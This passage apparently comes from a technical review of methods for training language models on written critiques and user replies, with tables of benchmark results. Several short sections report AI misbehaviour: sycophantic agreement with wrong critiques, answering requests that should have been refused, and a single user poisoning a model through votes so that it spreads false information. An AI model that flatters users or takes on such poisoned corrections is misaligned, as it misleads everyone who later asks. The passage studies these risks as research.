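RLTF adds this loss to reinforcement learning. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used it alone, then had the model answer questions in the normal way. In an invented example, a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20 per cent discount, and an answer gives the original price as 40 × 1.2 = 48 dollars. The critique explains that the discount was 20 per cent of the original price, which was therefore 40 / 0.8 = 50 dollars. The model is trained to produce this critique but not the answer "48".

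The training set had 50,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with answers taken from the web. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, wrote the critiques, making some mistakes, and judged 56 per cent of the answers correct. Training on these critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six maths tests from 37.8 per cent to 57.1. SFT on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions reached 50.4. Critiques are longer than answers, but a version with shorter critiques still reached 55.2 per cent, so the extra text doesn't explain the whole lead. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0.

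How well the method works depends heavily on what the critiques contain. When Luo and colleagues applied it to their own feedback, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent. Chen also co-wrote that study, so the poor result is unlikely to come from ignorance of the method. GPT-5-nano had been told to describe each answer in general terms and not to mention where it went wrong. A remark such as "correct and clear" contains no mathematics, whereas the critique of the shirt calculation includes a correct solution. Some of the benefit of critique fine-tuning probably comes from such solutions.

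For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and running code, the feedback is often simply what happens next. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained agents to predict it. Their method, SELF, adds a prediction loss to the self-distillation loss of SDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SELF}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(f_k \mid h, a, f_{<k}).$$

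Here $h$ is the task history, $a$ is the agent's action, and $f$ is the $M$-token response to that action. Suppose a customer-service agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, and the shop's system returns an error. The prediction loss trains the model to predict this error from the order's status. The distillation loss makes the model less likely to attempt the cancellation, because the self-teacher has the error message in its prompt.

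Guo and colleagues tested SELF on simulated customer service (τ-bench Retail) and on tasks that an agent completes by writing code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. A τ-bench task counted as completed if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| Training | 4B model, τ-bench | 4B model, AppWorld | 8B model, τ-bench | 8B model, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
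| None | 27.2 | 16.7 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| SDPO | 30.4 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| SELF | 38.7 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 35.7 |

Neither loss helped much alone. The 4B model completed 29.4 per cent of the τ-bench tasks with distillation only and 20.1 per cent with prediction only, and the latter was fewer than before training. Prediction seems to help by improving the teacher. When the 4B model could read the feedback, it completed 30.1 per cent of the tasks after training without the prediction loss and 46.7 per cent after training with it. A model that has learned when errors occur apparently makes better use of the errors it reads.

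The reverse effect is harder to interpret. The 4B model predicted τ-bench responses correctly 37 per cent of the time after training on prediction alone, and 73 per cent after training on both losses. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two losses reinforce each other. But each model learned from its own attempts, and the model trained only on prediction became a worse agent, so poorer practice data may explain its lower accuracy.

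SELF also harmed the model's performance on other tasks less than SDPO did. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the 4B model scored 34.4 before training, 31.0 after SDPO and 34.5 after SELF.

### Feedback as labels

*Text2Grad* converts a critique into rewards for parts of an answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o write critiques and list the good and poor phrases in each answer. A reward model with 8 billion weights learned to produce both the critique and the lists. Each token $y_t$ in a good phrase gets a reward $\delta_t$ of 1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. The basic update to the weights follows

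$$\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In practice, the rewards go into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm that also takes later rewards into account and limits the size of each update. Wang and colleagues report better results in summarization, programming and question answering than PPO achieves with one reward per answer.

Their own example shows how much the conversion can lose. The feedback criticized a summary for leaving out the writer's worry that a publisher might reject the manuscript. The list of good phrases contained "200 page unpublished novel", and the list of poor ones contained "first time author" and "finding a good editor". An omission has no location in the text, so the penalty fell on two phrases that the critique didn't mention, and none of the rewards encourages the model to add the missing worry. The example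 is typical of the data, since the posts came from Scheurer and colleagues' summarization study, where most of the feedback was about omissions. SDPO has an advantage here because its teacher can raise the probability of words that are not in the answer.

The reward model also mislabels tokens. For summaries, 58 per cent of the tokens it marked as poor were poor according to the reference labels, and it found 43 per cent of all the tokens those labels marked as poor. It did better on programs, at 84 and 71 per cent, presumably because a bug has a more definite location than a weakness in a summary.

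Language feedback models reduce the critique even further, to a yes or no for each action. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, showed GPT-4 records of an agent at work and asked which steps had helped. In one record the task was to put two candles in a drawer. The agent closed drawer 6 in step 27 and put a candle in drawer 1 in step 28. GPT-4 listed step 28 as helpful but not step 27. A model with 770 million weights learned to make these judgments, and the agent then learned by SFT to repeat the actions that the small model approved:

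$$-\sum_{(x,v,a)\,:\,\text{approved}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, v),$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $v$ a description of the situation and $a$ the action. The share of tasks completed rose by 1.3 to 2.2 points on three sets of tasks, for example from 62.6 to 64.1 per cent in a simulated kitchen. After the agent had also practised in the test environments, with only the small model's judgments to guide it, it completed 74.6 per cent of the kitchen tasks.

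GPT-4 was more useful for judging actions than for choosing them. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 name the best action, with the same limit on how much text it could write, the agent completed only 56.0 per cent of the kitchen tasks. But the agent isn't told why an approved action helped, and training leaves out rejected actions, so the agent learns nothing about what to avoid. The researchers also trained a version of the small model to explain its judgments. People could use these explanations to check the data, but the agent's loss didn't include them.

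Reducing written feedback to a single number for the whole answer loses the most information. Luo and colleagues point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both become a score of 0.8.

### Using feedback only after failure

MulFeRL keeps the numerical reward and uses words only where GRPO learns nothing, when all the answers in a group fail. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use feedback to get some correct answers in exactly these cases:

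1. The model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and an automatic checker marks each as right or wrong. If the results are mixed, GRPO updates the model as usual. If all eight are right, there is no update.
2. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o describes the main error and how to fix it. The model writes eight more answers with this feedback inserted at the start of its reasoning. It gets up to two such rounds.
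3. If some of the new answers are right, GRPO learns from the differences between them.
4. If all the new answers are right, GRPO again has nothing to compare. The method then pairs new answers with failed ones from the previous round and trains on the pairs.

The loss for these pairs resembles DPO's. For a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\tau\,[\,s_\theta(y^+) - s_\theta(y^-) - \gamma\,]\bigr), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}.$$

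Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ stops long answers from dominating. The constant $\tau$ sets the steepness of the loss, and $\gamma$ sets the lead that the right answer should have. The context $c$ contains whatever feedback the model had when it wrote the answer. The method therefore raises the probability of a corrected answer given the feedback, unlike ILF, and relies on the improvement carrying over to questions without feedback.

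The improvement carried over to tests without feedback. On eight such tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 50.3 per cent before training, 61.2 after GRPO, 61.5 after SDPO, 62.8 after RLTF-FM and 68.4 after MulFeRL. All the methods that used feedback got it from GPT-4o. The methods did not use equal amounts of computing, since MulFeRL may generate 24 answers to a question while GRPO generates eight. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, removing the new answers generated after feedback lowered accuracy on 500 maths problems from 78.7 to 70.8 per cent, and removing the loss for pairs lowered it to 76.1 per cent.

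### Are numerical rewards unnecessary?

The title of Luo and colleagues' paper claims that models can learn without scalar rewards (single numbers). Their comparison with GRPO was fair in one important respect, because both methods learned from the same judge. GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback for FCP and the scores for GRPO in the same response. But the comparison does not show how FCP compares with GRPO at its best, because GRPO could instead use scores from a program, which can check most maths answers directly and may be more reliable than GPT-5-nano.

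FCP also relied on numbers more than the title suggests. To choose the training examples, the researchers needed to know which answers were correct. GPT-5-nano had the correct answer in its prompt, and its scores determined which feedback counted as praise. The experiment shows that the training loss doesn't need a number, but it doesn't show that the whole process can work without checking whether answers are correct.

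SELF provides better evidence on that point, because it used no rewards or labels of success and still beat GRPO, which had rewards. But the two methods learned from different information, since SELF trained on the text that tools and programs returned, while GRPO's updates depended on the final result. Words can evidently replace a reward when the environment responds informatively to each action. The comparison doesn't show whether adding rewards would improve SELF further. Rewards might not help every method, since SDPO's success rate on τ-bench fell from 30.4 to 22.5 per cent when its feedback included the correct solution and a statement of success or failure.

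Tayal and colleagues raise a more basic objection to training on unabridged critiques: a model may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. They cite earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. FCP's accuracy was 17.1 per cent with harsh criticism in its prompt, which shows how strongly those words can affect such a model's answers. The Bayes formula implies a similar problem in training. If critics often praise flattering but false answers, the probability of praise, $p(z \mid x, y)$, is high for those answers, so conditioning on praise makes them more likely. A reward model trained on the same critics' choices would also favour them.

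Luo and colleagues tested rougher feedback. Accuracy in mathematics was 32.8 per cent with casual remarks in the style of ordinary users and 35.3 per cent with professional-style reviews in the same set-up. But GPT-5-nano wrote the casual remarks too, with access to the correct answer, so they were probably vague more often than mistaken.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing bad critiques when they replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker critic. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell to 57.9 per cent with SDPO and 58.4 with RLTF, both below the 61.2 per cent that GRPO reached with no critiques at all. MulFeRL fell to 61.3 per cent, so it lost its advantage over GRPO but did no worse. MulFeRL uses critiques only after complete failure and updates the model only when the checker finds a correct answer, so a bad critique mostly wastes computing time. Few corrections from people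 come with such a checker, since no program can determine, for example, whether a summary misses the point.

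## Can ordinary user replies serve as corrections?

Users correct chatbots far more often than paid annotators do. They complain, ask for changes or rephrase their questions, usually to get a better answer rather than to teach the model. Early chatbots that learned after deployment had to ask for corrections, but current models can interpret many replies without asking, so a developer can try to train on conversation logs as they are. But the logs don't show which answers were good, and users can be vague, polite, mistaken or hostile.

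### How a reply becomes a training signal

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to users' replies. They divided each conversation into interactions $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the model's answer and $o$ is the user's next message. In the self-teacher's prompt, $o$ replaces the feedback, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.

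In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.50 without this reply in the prompt and 0.05 with it. The comma's advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.50)$, about −2.3, so training makes the comma less probable. The probability it loses goes to the other tokens, including the one that ends the answer. "YES" is equally suitable with or without the reply, so its advantage should be close to zero or positive.

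Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method maximises the unobserved reward of the user who replied. It assumes that the self-teacher follows the same Bayes formula as a feedback-conditional policy, so that a message raises the probability of the answers most likely to provoke it. This assumption fits complaints poorly. Users write "I said YES or NO only" after long answers and hardly ever after a bare "YES", so by the formula the complaint should make the long answer more probable. The method works only if the complaint makes the long answer less probable, which happens because the prompt tells the self-teacher to use the message as guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their assumptions as idealised, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theory.

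### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat, which is a collection of conversations between real users and OpenAI's models. WildFeedback keeps about 3 per cent of those conversations, chosen for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for revision. About 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback contain at least one user reply to an answer, and these gave about 50,000 interactions.

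GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the training was not on-policy. The four models in the experiment learned from older models' mistakes, which they might not have made themselves. Correcting for this would require the older models' token probabilities, which the logs don't contain.

The table shows percentage scores before and after training. A judge model compares answers in AlpacaEval 2.0 and the two parts of Arena-Hard. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

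| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

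The results are mixed. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, which are mostly about mathematics and programming. Most changes in the Olmo models' scores were under one point, too small to interpret without error margins.

Selecting the conversations helped slightly. Qwen3-8B scored 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval with the selected WildChat conversations and 50.7 with the same number chosen at random, while its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Training on the unselected user replies still did far less damage than SFT on the logged answers, which cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent.

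Kleine Buening and colleagues did not train a model on replies taken from other conversations, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from what users wrote. They did examine the token advantages in a few examples. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative advantages. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. Unrelated replies seem to cause little change, at least in these examples, though they occasionally produced weakly positive advantages, as if changing the subject meant the user was satisfied.

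### Learning one user's preferences

The same method can adapt a model to one person. In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B played the user and judged the results. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent of the time after 200. Training worked at least as well as putting a description of the user's preferences in the prompt. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

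In a second test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and largely kept the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable for these more complex preferences.

These simulated users were easier to learn from than real ones. They had instructions to comment only on the preference in question, whereas real users comment on many things or don't comment at all. The judge had instructions to ignore factual errors and consider only style, so a summary could win by being shorter even if it left out something important.

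Kleine Buening and colleagues did not check whether a preference stays within its scope. One of their simulated users disliked emojis in all answers, so a model that never used emojis again would get a perfect score. If a user objected to emojis only in emails to their boss, the test would also have to check whether the model still used them in other emails. The quick reversal also has a drawback if several people use the same model, because two users with opposite tastes could keep undoing each other's corrections.

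*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses a person's earlier conversations as well as their replies, and reports improvements for individual users. Training used a fixed set of conversations, as in the main experiment with WildFeedback. Its authors expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it, but did not test this.

### Does the content of a reply help?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report a less favourable result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled the users' messages in 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of those late in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it picked out contained no feedback.

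To test whether the content of complaints helps, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to the original request, either from scratch or with the old answer and the complaint in its prompt. They then used SFT to train two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. This is close to ILF, with a stronger model writing the refinements. They repeated the experiment with a second collection of conversations, LMSYS. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

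| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases but lowered WildBench scores every time. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are clear and detailed, while complaints teach a model to infer what the user hasn't said. A model that does this may follow a clear request less closely.

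Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They started with good answers to 500 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert errors. One error removes the condition from a database command, so it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. For the database error, the three levels of feedback might be "only delete the inactive accounts", "this deletes every account" and "that's wrong". The table shows the percentage of revisions that fixed the error.

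| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| States that something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| States what is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| States how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even a reply like "What are you talking about?" can be useful, especially to a weaker model. In a test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, Gemini's revisions addressed the complaint 89 per cent of the time when it had read the complaint and 70 per cent when it hadn't. For Qwen, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent.

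The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pick the better revision. For the inserted errors, it picked the corrected one in 55 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 81 per cent of Qwen's. For the real complaints, the figures were 34 and 54 per cent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that judge models tend to miss the corrections that a model couldn't have made without help, and that style affects their choices too much.

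The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because a model also judged which revisions had dealt with the complaint. Its judgments agreed well with human annotators' on the inserted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but the kappa was only 0.24 on the real complaints.

Misjudgment could explain another of Liu and colleagues' results. A reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's two new answers to LMSYS requests, and the answer that used the complaint won only 48 per cent of the comparisons, even though the reward model's prompt included the complaint. Misjudgment is a weaker explanation for the WildBench scores, because GPT-4 graded both WildBench and MT-Bench and did find an improvement on MT-Bench. The benchmark questions were also not the ones that users had complained about, so grading the answers didn't require noticing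 that a particular error was gone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, although they expect their findings to hold for training.

Their data points to another explanation, which is that many complaints may apply only to the person making them. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe will give one to everybody who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash remove feedback of this kind. It classified only 47.9 per cent of the feedback as applying to everyone with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its decisions. Liu and colleagues report no such filter. If their conversations were similar, about half of the complaints taught the models to add things that most people hadn't asked for, which would do the most harm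 on detailed requests like WildBench's. SDPO on WildFeedback carries the same risk.

### Polite replies to failures

Positive replies are no easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Others may say thank you only out of politeness.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied models that learn from such replies every night. An agent with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user responded to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts had succeeded, and at night a LoRA adapter learned to repeat those, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The study covered 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

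Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the untrained agent scored about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two weeks.

Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate model with 0.6 billion weights, which saw the user's request and reaction but not the agent's work. With users who sometimes gave up politely, three of five runs collapsed to a score between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one of these runs, a shopper asked for loafers and the agent bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The separate model gave the exchange the highest score, so the agent learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

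An improved judge first discarded reactions that weren't clear verdicts on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the earlier judge. With it, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but a single polite give-up on the first night ruined the fifth. The other four also declined later, to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcome, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

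A better judge can't help when users don't know that the agent has failed. In τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, customers see the conversation but not the database in which the agent makes changes. Many thanked the agent for bookings or refunds that it had got wrong. As a result, 80 per cent of the attempts that it learned from were failures. After this training, the 1.7B model completed 4 per cent of test tasks, down from 23 per cent. Training only on real successes also lowered the share, to 13 per cent, so mistaken thanks can't account for the whole drop. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance.

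Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the attempts the agent learned from (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an agent that has stopped buying anything can produce only failures. The first night is better evidence because all runs started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the agent learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven runs collapsed, and none of the other 13 did.

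This is a single author's study of very small models with simulated users, so its figures may not apply to commercial chatbots. WebShop is also an unusually fragile test, because the agent mainly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps, and one or two bad examples could undo that. A large model that learns from thousands of people at once should be less sensitive to any single reply. But averaging over many replies doesn't remove an error that most users share, and many people are polite about failures or can't see them.

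SDPO, too, might reinforce a failed answer when the user replies politely. If a thank-you after a failed attempt raises the probability the self-teacher assigns to the old answer, that answer's tokens get positive advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues included positive reactions among their examples, but didn't separately examine thanks that followed failed attempts.

### Mistaken and malicious corrections

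A user may also give a clear correction that is wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user replies "No, it's Sydney." SDPO does no harm if the self-teacher still gives "Canberra" a high probability. If the self-teacher shifts probability to "Sydney" instead, training makes the model less likely to give the correct answer to everyone who asks the question.

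Models frequently abandon correct answers when someone challenges them, according to earlier findings cited in *Room to Reconsider* (2026). The paper's own experiments suggest that the balance between giving up correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before it answers. The self-teacher in SDPO writes nothing before it assigns probabilities to the old answer, so it has no chance to work out whether the user is right. This may make it more likely to accept a false correction, but no one seems to have tested that.

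Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. Their theoretical argument implies the same problem, because a method that maximises the reward of whoever replied will also serve a user who wants misleading or harmful answers. They suggest adding principles about safety and honesty to the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets replies. This resembles the use of a constitution, but they did not try it.

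The other methods offer only partial protection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filter feedback by whether it should apply to everyone, which may remove some false corrections, but they didn't measure how many. Kongsilp's judge ignores unclear replies, but it has no access to the agent's work, so it can't tell when a clear complaint is unfounded. Kongsilp recommends trusting users' verdicts only where users can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. Such outcomes are rare for advice or the tone of an email.

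Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user who set out to manipulate a model could make it give false information to everyone by voting on its answers. Their experiments used votes, but written replies give a user more control over what the model learns.

Training a separate LoRA adapter for each user would confine most of the damage to the person who caused it. A user's false claim about Australia's capital would affect only that user's answers, and a developer could remove the adapter. Separate adapters wouldn't stop people from gradually training their own copy of the model to ignore its safety rules, a risk that Kleine Buening and colleagues associate particularly with continual personalisation.

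## How often is a correction applied where it does not belong, and can training prevent it?

If a model gives everyone a vegan pasta recipe because one person wanted one, it has overgeneralized that person's correction. The studies of user replies did not measure how often this happens. Stephan and colleagues measured it for 100 written instructions that, like the emoji sentence, apply only in certain situations. They also developed Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), a training method to prevent it.

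### How to measure overgeneralization

The researchers wrote half of the 100 instructions themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each specifies an effect and the situation where it applies, for example "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared" or "When talking about cars, speak like a pirate". Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion weights, learned one instruction at a time, and the main results are averages over all the instructions.

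The tests used in-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. For example, one instruction was to answer Python programming questions with only code. A request for a basic queue class in Python is in-scope, a question about good C++ libraries is near-scope, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out-of-scope.

For each prompt $x$, a score $s(x, y, \bar{y})$ between −1 and 1 compares the adapted model's answer $y$ with the original model's answer $\bar{y}$. Fixed rules determine the score for 14 of the instructions, such as one to use "lol" in text messages to friends. For these, the score is 1 if only $y$ follows the instruction, −1 if only $\bar{y}$ does, and 0 if both or neither do. For the other instructions, GPT-4 judged on a five-point scale which answer followed the instruction better, and the researchers converted its rating to the same range.

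Two averages summarise the scores:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{in-scope}}\left[s(x,y,\bar{y})\right], \qquad S_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{near- or out-of-scope}}\left[\,|s(x,y,\bar{y})|\,\right].$$

The in-scope score $S_{\text{in}}$ should be high and the out-of-scope change $S_{\text{out}}$ should be low. The absolute value makes any change outside the scope count against the method. If the adapted model starts writing "lol" to the user's landlord, that counts as a change, and so does dropping a "lol" that the original model would have written to someone else. The overall score gives both goals equal weight:

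$$S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}} + (1 - S_{\text{out}})}{2}.$$

A model that ignored the instruction completely would score 0 on both averages and 0.5 overall, so a method is useful only if it scores above 0.5 overall.

$S_{\text{out}}$ is not quite a frequency. Under the fixed rules, a value of 0.5 means that half of the answers changed, but with GPT-4's graded verdicts, it could also mean that every answer changed halfway.

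### How C3PO works

C3PO turns one sentence of feedback into a training set that shows both where the feedback applies and where it doesn't:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts that are slightly broader than the situation in the feedback. If the situation is direct messages on social media, one category might be making plans to meet a friend, which people also do in other ways.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts and near-scope prompts. For the near-scope ones, it first notes which topics it must avoid, then writes the prompts, then revises any that fall within the scope after all. In an example that the researchers gave it, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus planes, and a draft about an Airbus crash caused by poor quality becomes one about a Boeing crash.
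3. A public collection of varied instructions supplies the out-of-scope prompts, which are the same for every piece of feedback.
4. The model that is to learn the feedback answers all the prompts without seeing it. For the in-scope prompts, it then reads the feedback and its own answer, writes two or three sentences about what needs to change, and revises the answer.
5. A LoRA adapter learns from the results. On in-scope prompts, DPO trains it to prefer the revised answer to the original one. On all other prompts, SFT trains it to keep giving the original answers.

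The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}}).$$

For the emoji sentence, the first term makes an email to the boss without emojis more probable than the version with them. The second term penalises the model for making its original explanation of the tides less probable, and the third does the same for the original email to the user's sister. Dropping emojis everywhere would therefore raise the loss.

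The method worked well only when both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were above zero. Stephan and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2 and found that its exact value mattered little. The value of $\lambda_2$ mattered more, since raising it above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the feedback and hardly reduced overgeneralization any further. Near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones, so training the model too strongly to keep its old answers on near-scope prompts presumably also makes it less likely to change its answers on in-scope prompts.

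The procedure takes far more work than adding a sentence to a prompt. For each piece of feedback, GPT-4 wrote 960 prompts of each kind, 1,920 in total, including those set aside for testing. Mistral wrote 960 revisions in addition to its original answers. But no person had to do any of this work, and it is needed only once for each piece of feedback.

### What the comparison found

Stephan and colleagues compared C3PO with two prompting methods and three other training methods. Both prompts contained the feedback and told the model to apply it only where relevant. One also told the model to explain first whether the feedback was relevant. The first training method, context distillation, was SFT on the revised in-scope answers. The second, context distillation with negative examples, also trained on the original answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. The third was DPO alone, which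 is C3PO without its two SFT terms.

| Method | In-scope score | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation, with negative examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

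C3PO's overall score, for example, is $(0.563 + 1 - 0.150)/2 = 0.7065$.

Leaving a correction in the prompt doesn't prevent overgeneralization. Prompting had the highest in-scope score, but it changed out-of-scope answers almost as much as DPO alone did, even though the prompt told the model to be selective. Having the model reason about whether the correction was relevant halved these changes, but also made it ignore the correction more often where it applied. Adding negative examples to context distillation had the same two effects. In both cases, the overall score hardly changed.

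DPO alone did worse than leaving the model unchanged, which would score about 0.5. It changed answers outside the correction's scope more than answers inside it.

One instruction in the study was to use a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic. A near-scope prompt then asked for a discussion of how to develop a chatbot that helps patients with health insurance. The original model answered with a list of numbered steps. With the feedback in its prompt, it wrote a structured article and added an unrequested section about question-and-answer brochures. After training with context distillation or DPO, the model wrote its whole answer as questions and answers. After training with C3PO, it gave a list of numbered steps again.

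The results also indicate that negative examples are enough to limit overgeneralization. Context distillation with negative examples learned from the same near-scope and out-of-scope answers as C3PO, and its out-of-scope change was slightly lower. C3PO had a much higher in-scope score, 0.563 compared with 0.367, and the main difference between the methods is that C3PO learns the in-scope behaviour from pairs.

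The size of C3PO's lead depends partly on the overall score giving equal weight to following the feedback and leaving other answers alone. C3PO beats DPO alone, plain context distillation and prompting with reasoning on both measures, so it would lead them under any weighting. Ordinary prompting would beat C3PO if following the feedback mattered more than 3.1 times as much as leaving other answers alone. Context distillation with negative examples would beat it if leaving other answers alone mattered more than 11.5 times as much as following the feedback. That might be nearly true for someone who rarely writes to their boss, because nearly all of their prompts are outside the scope of the emoji sentence.

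### What the model learns from the pairs

In ordinary preference data, someone has judged which answer is better. C3PO instead always labels the revised answer as preferred, so predicting which answer is preferred means guessing which one is the revision.

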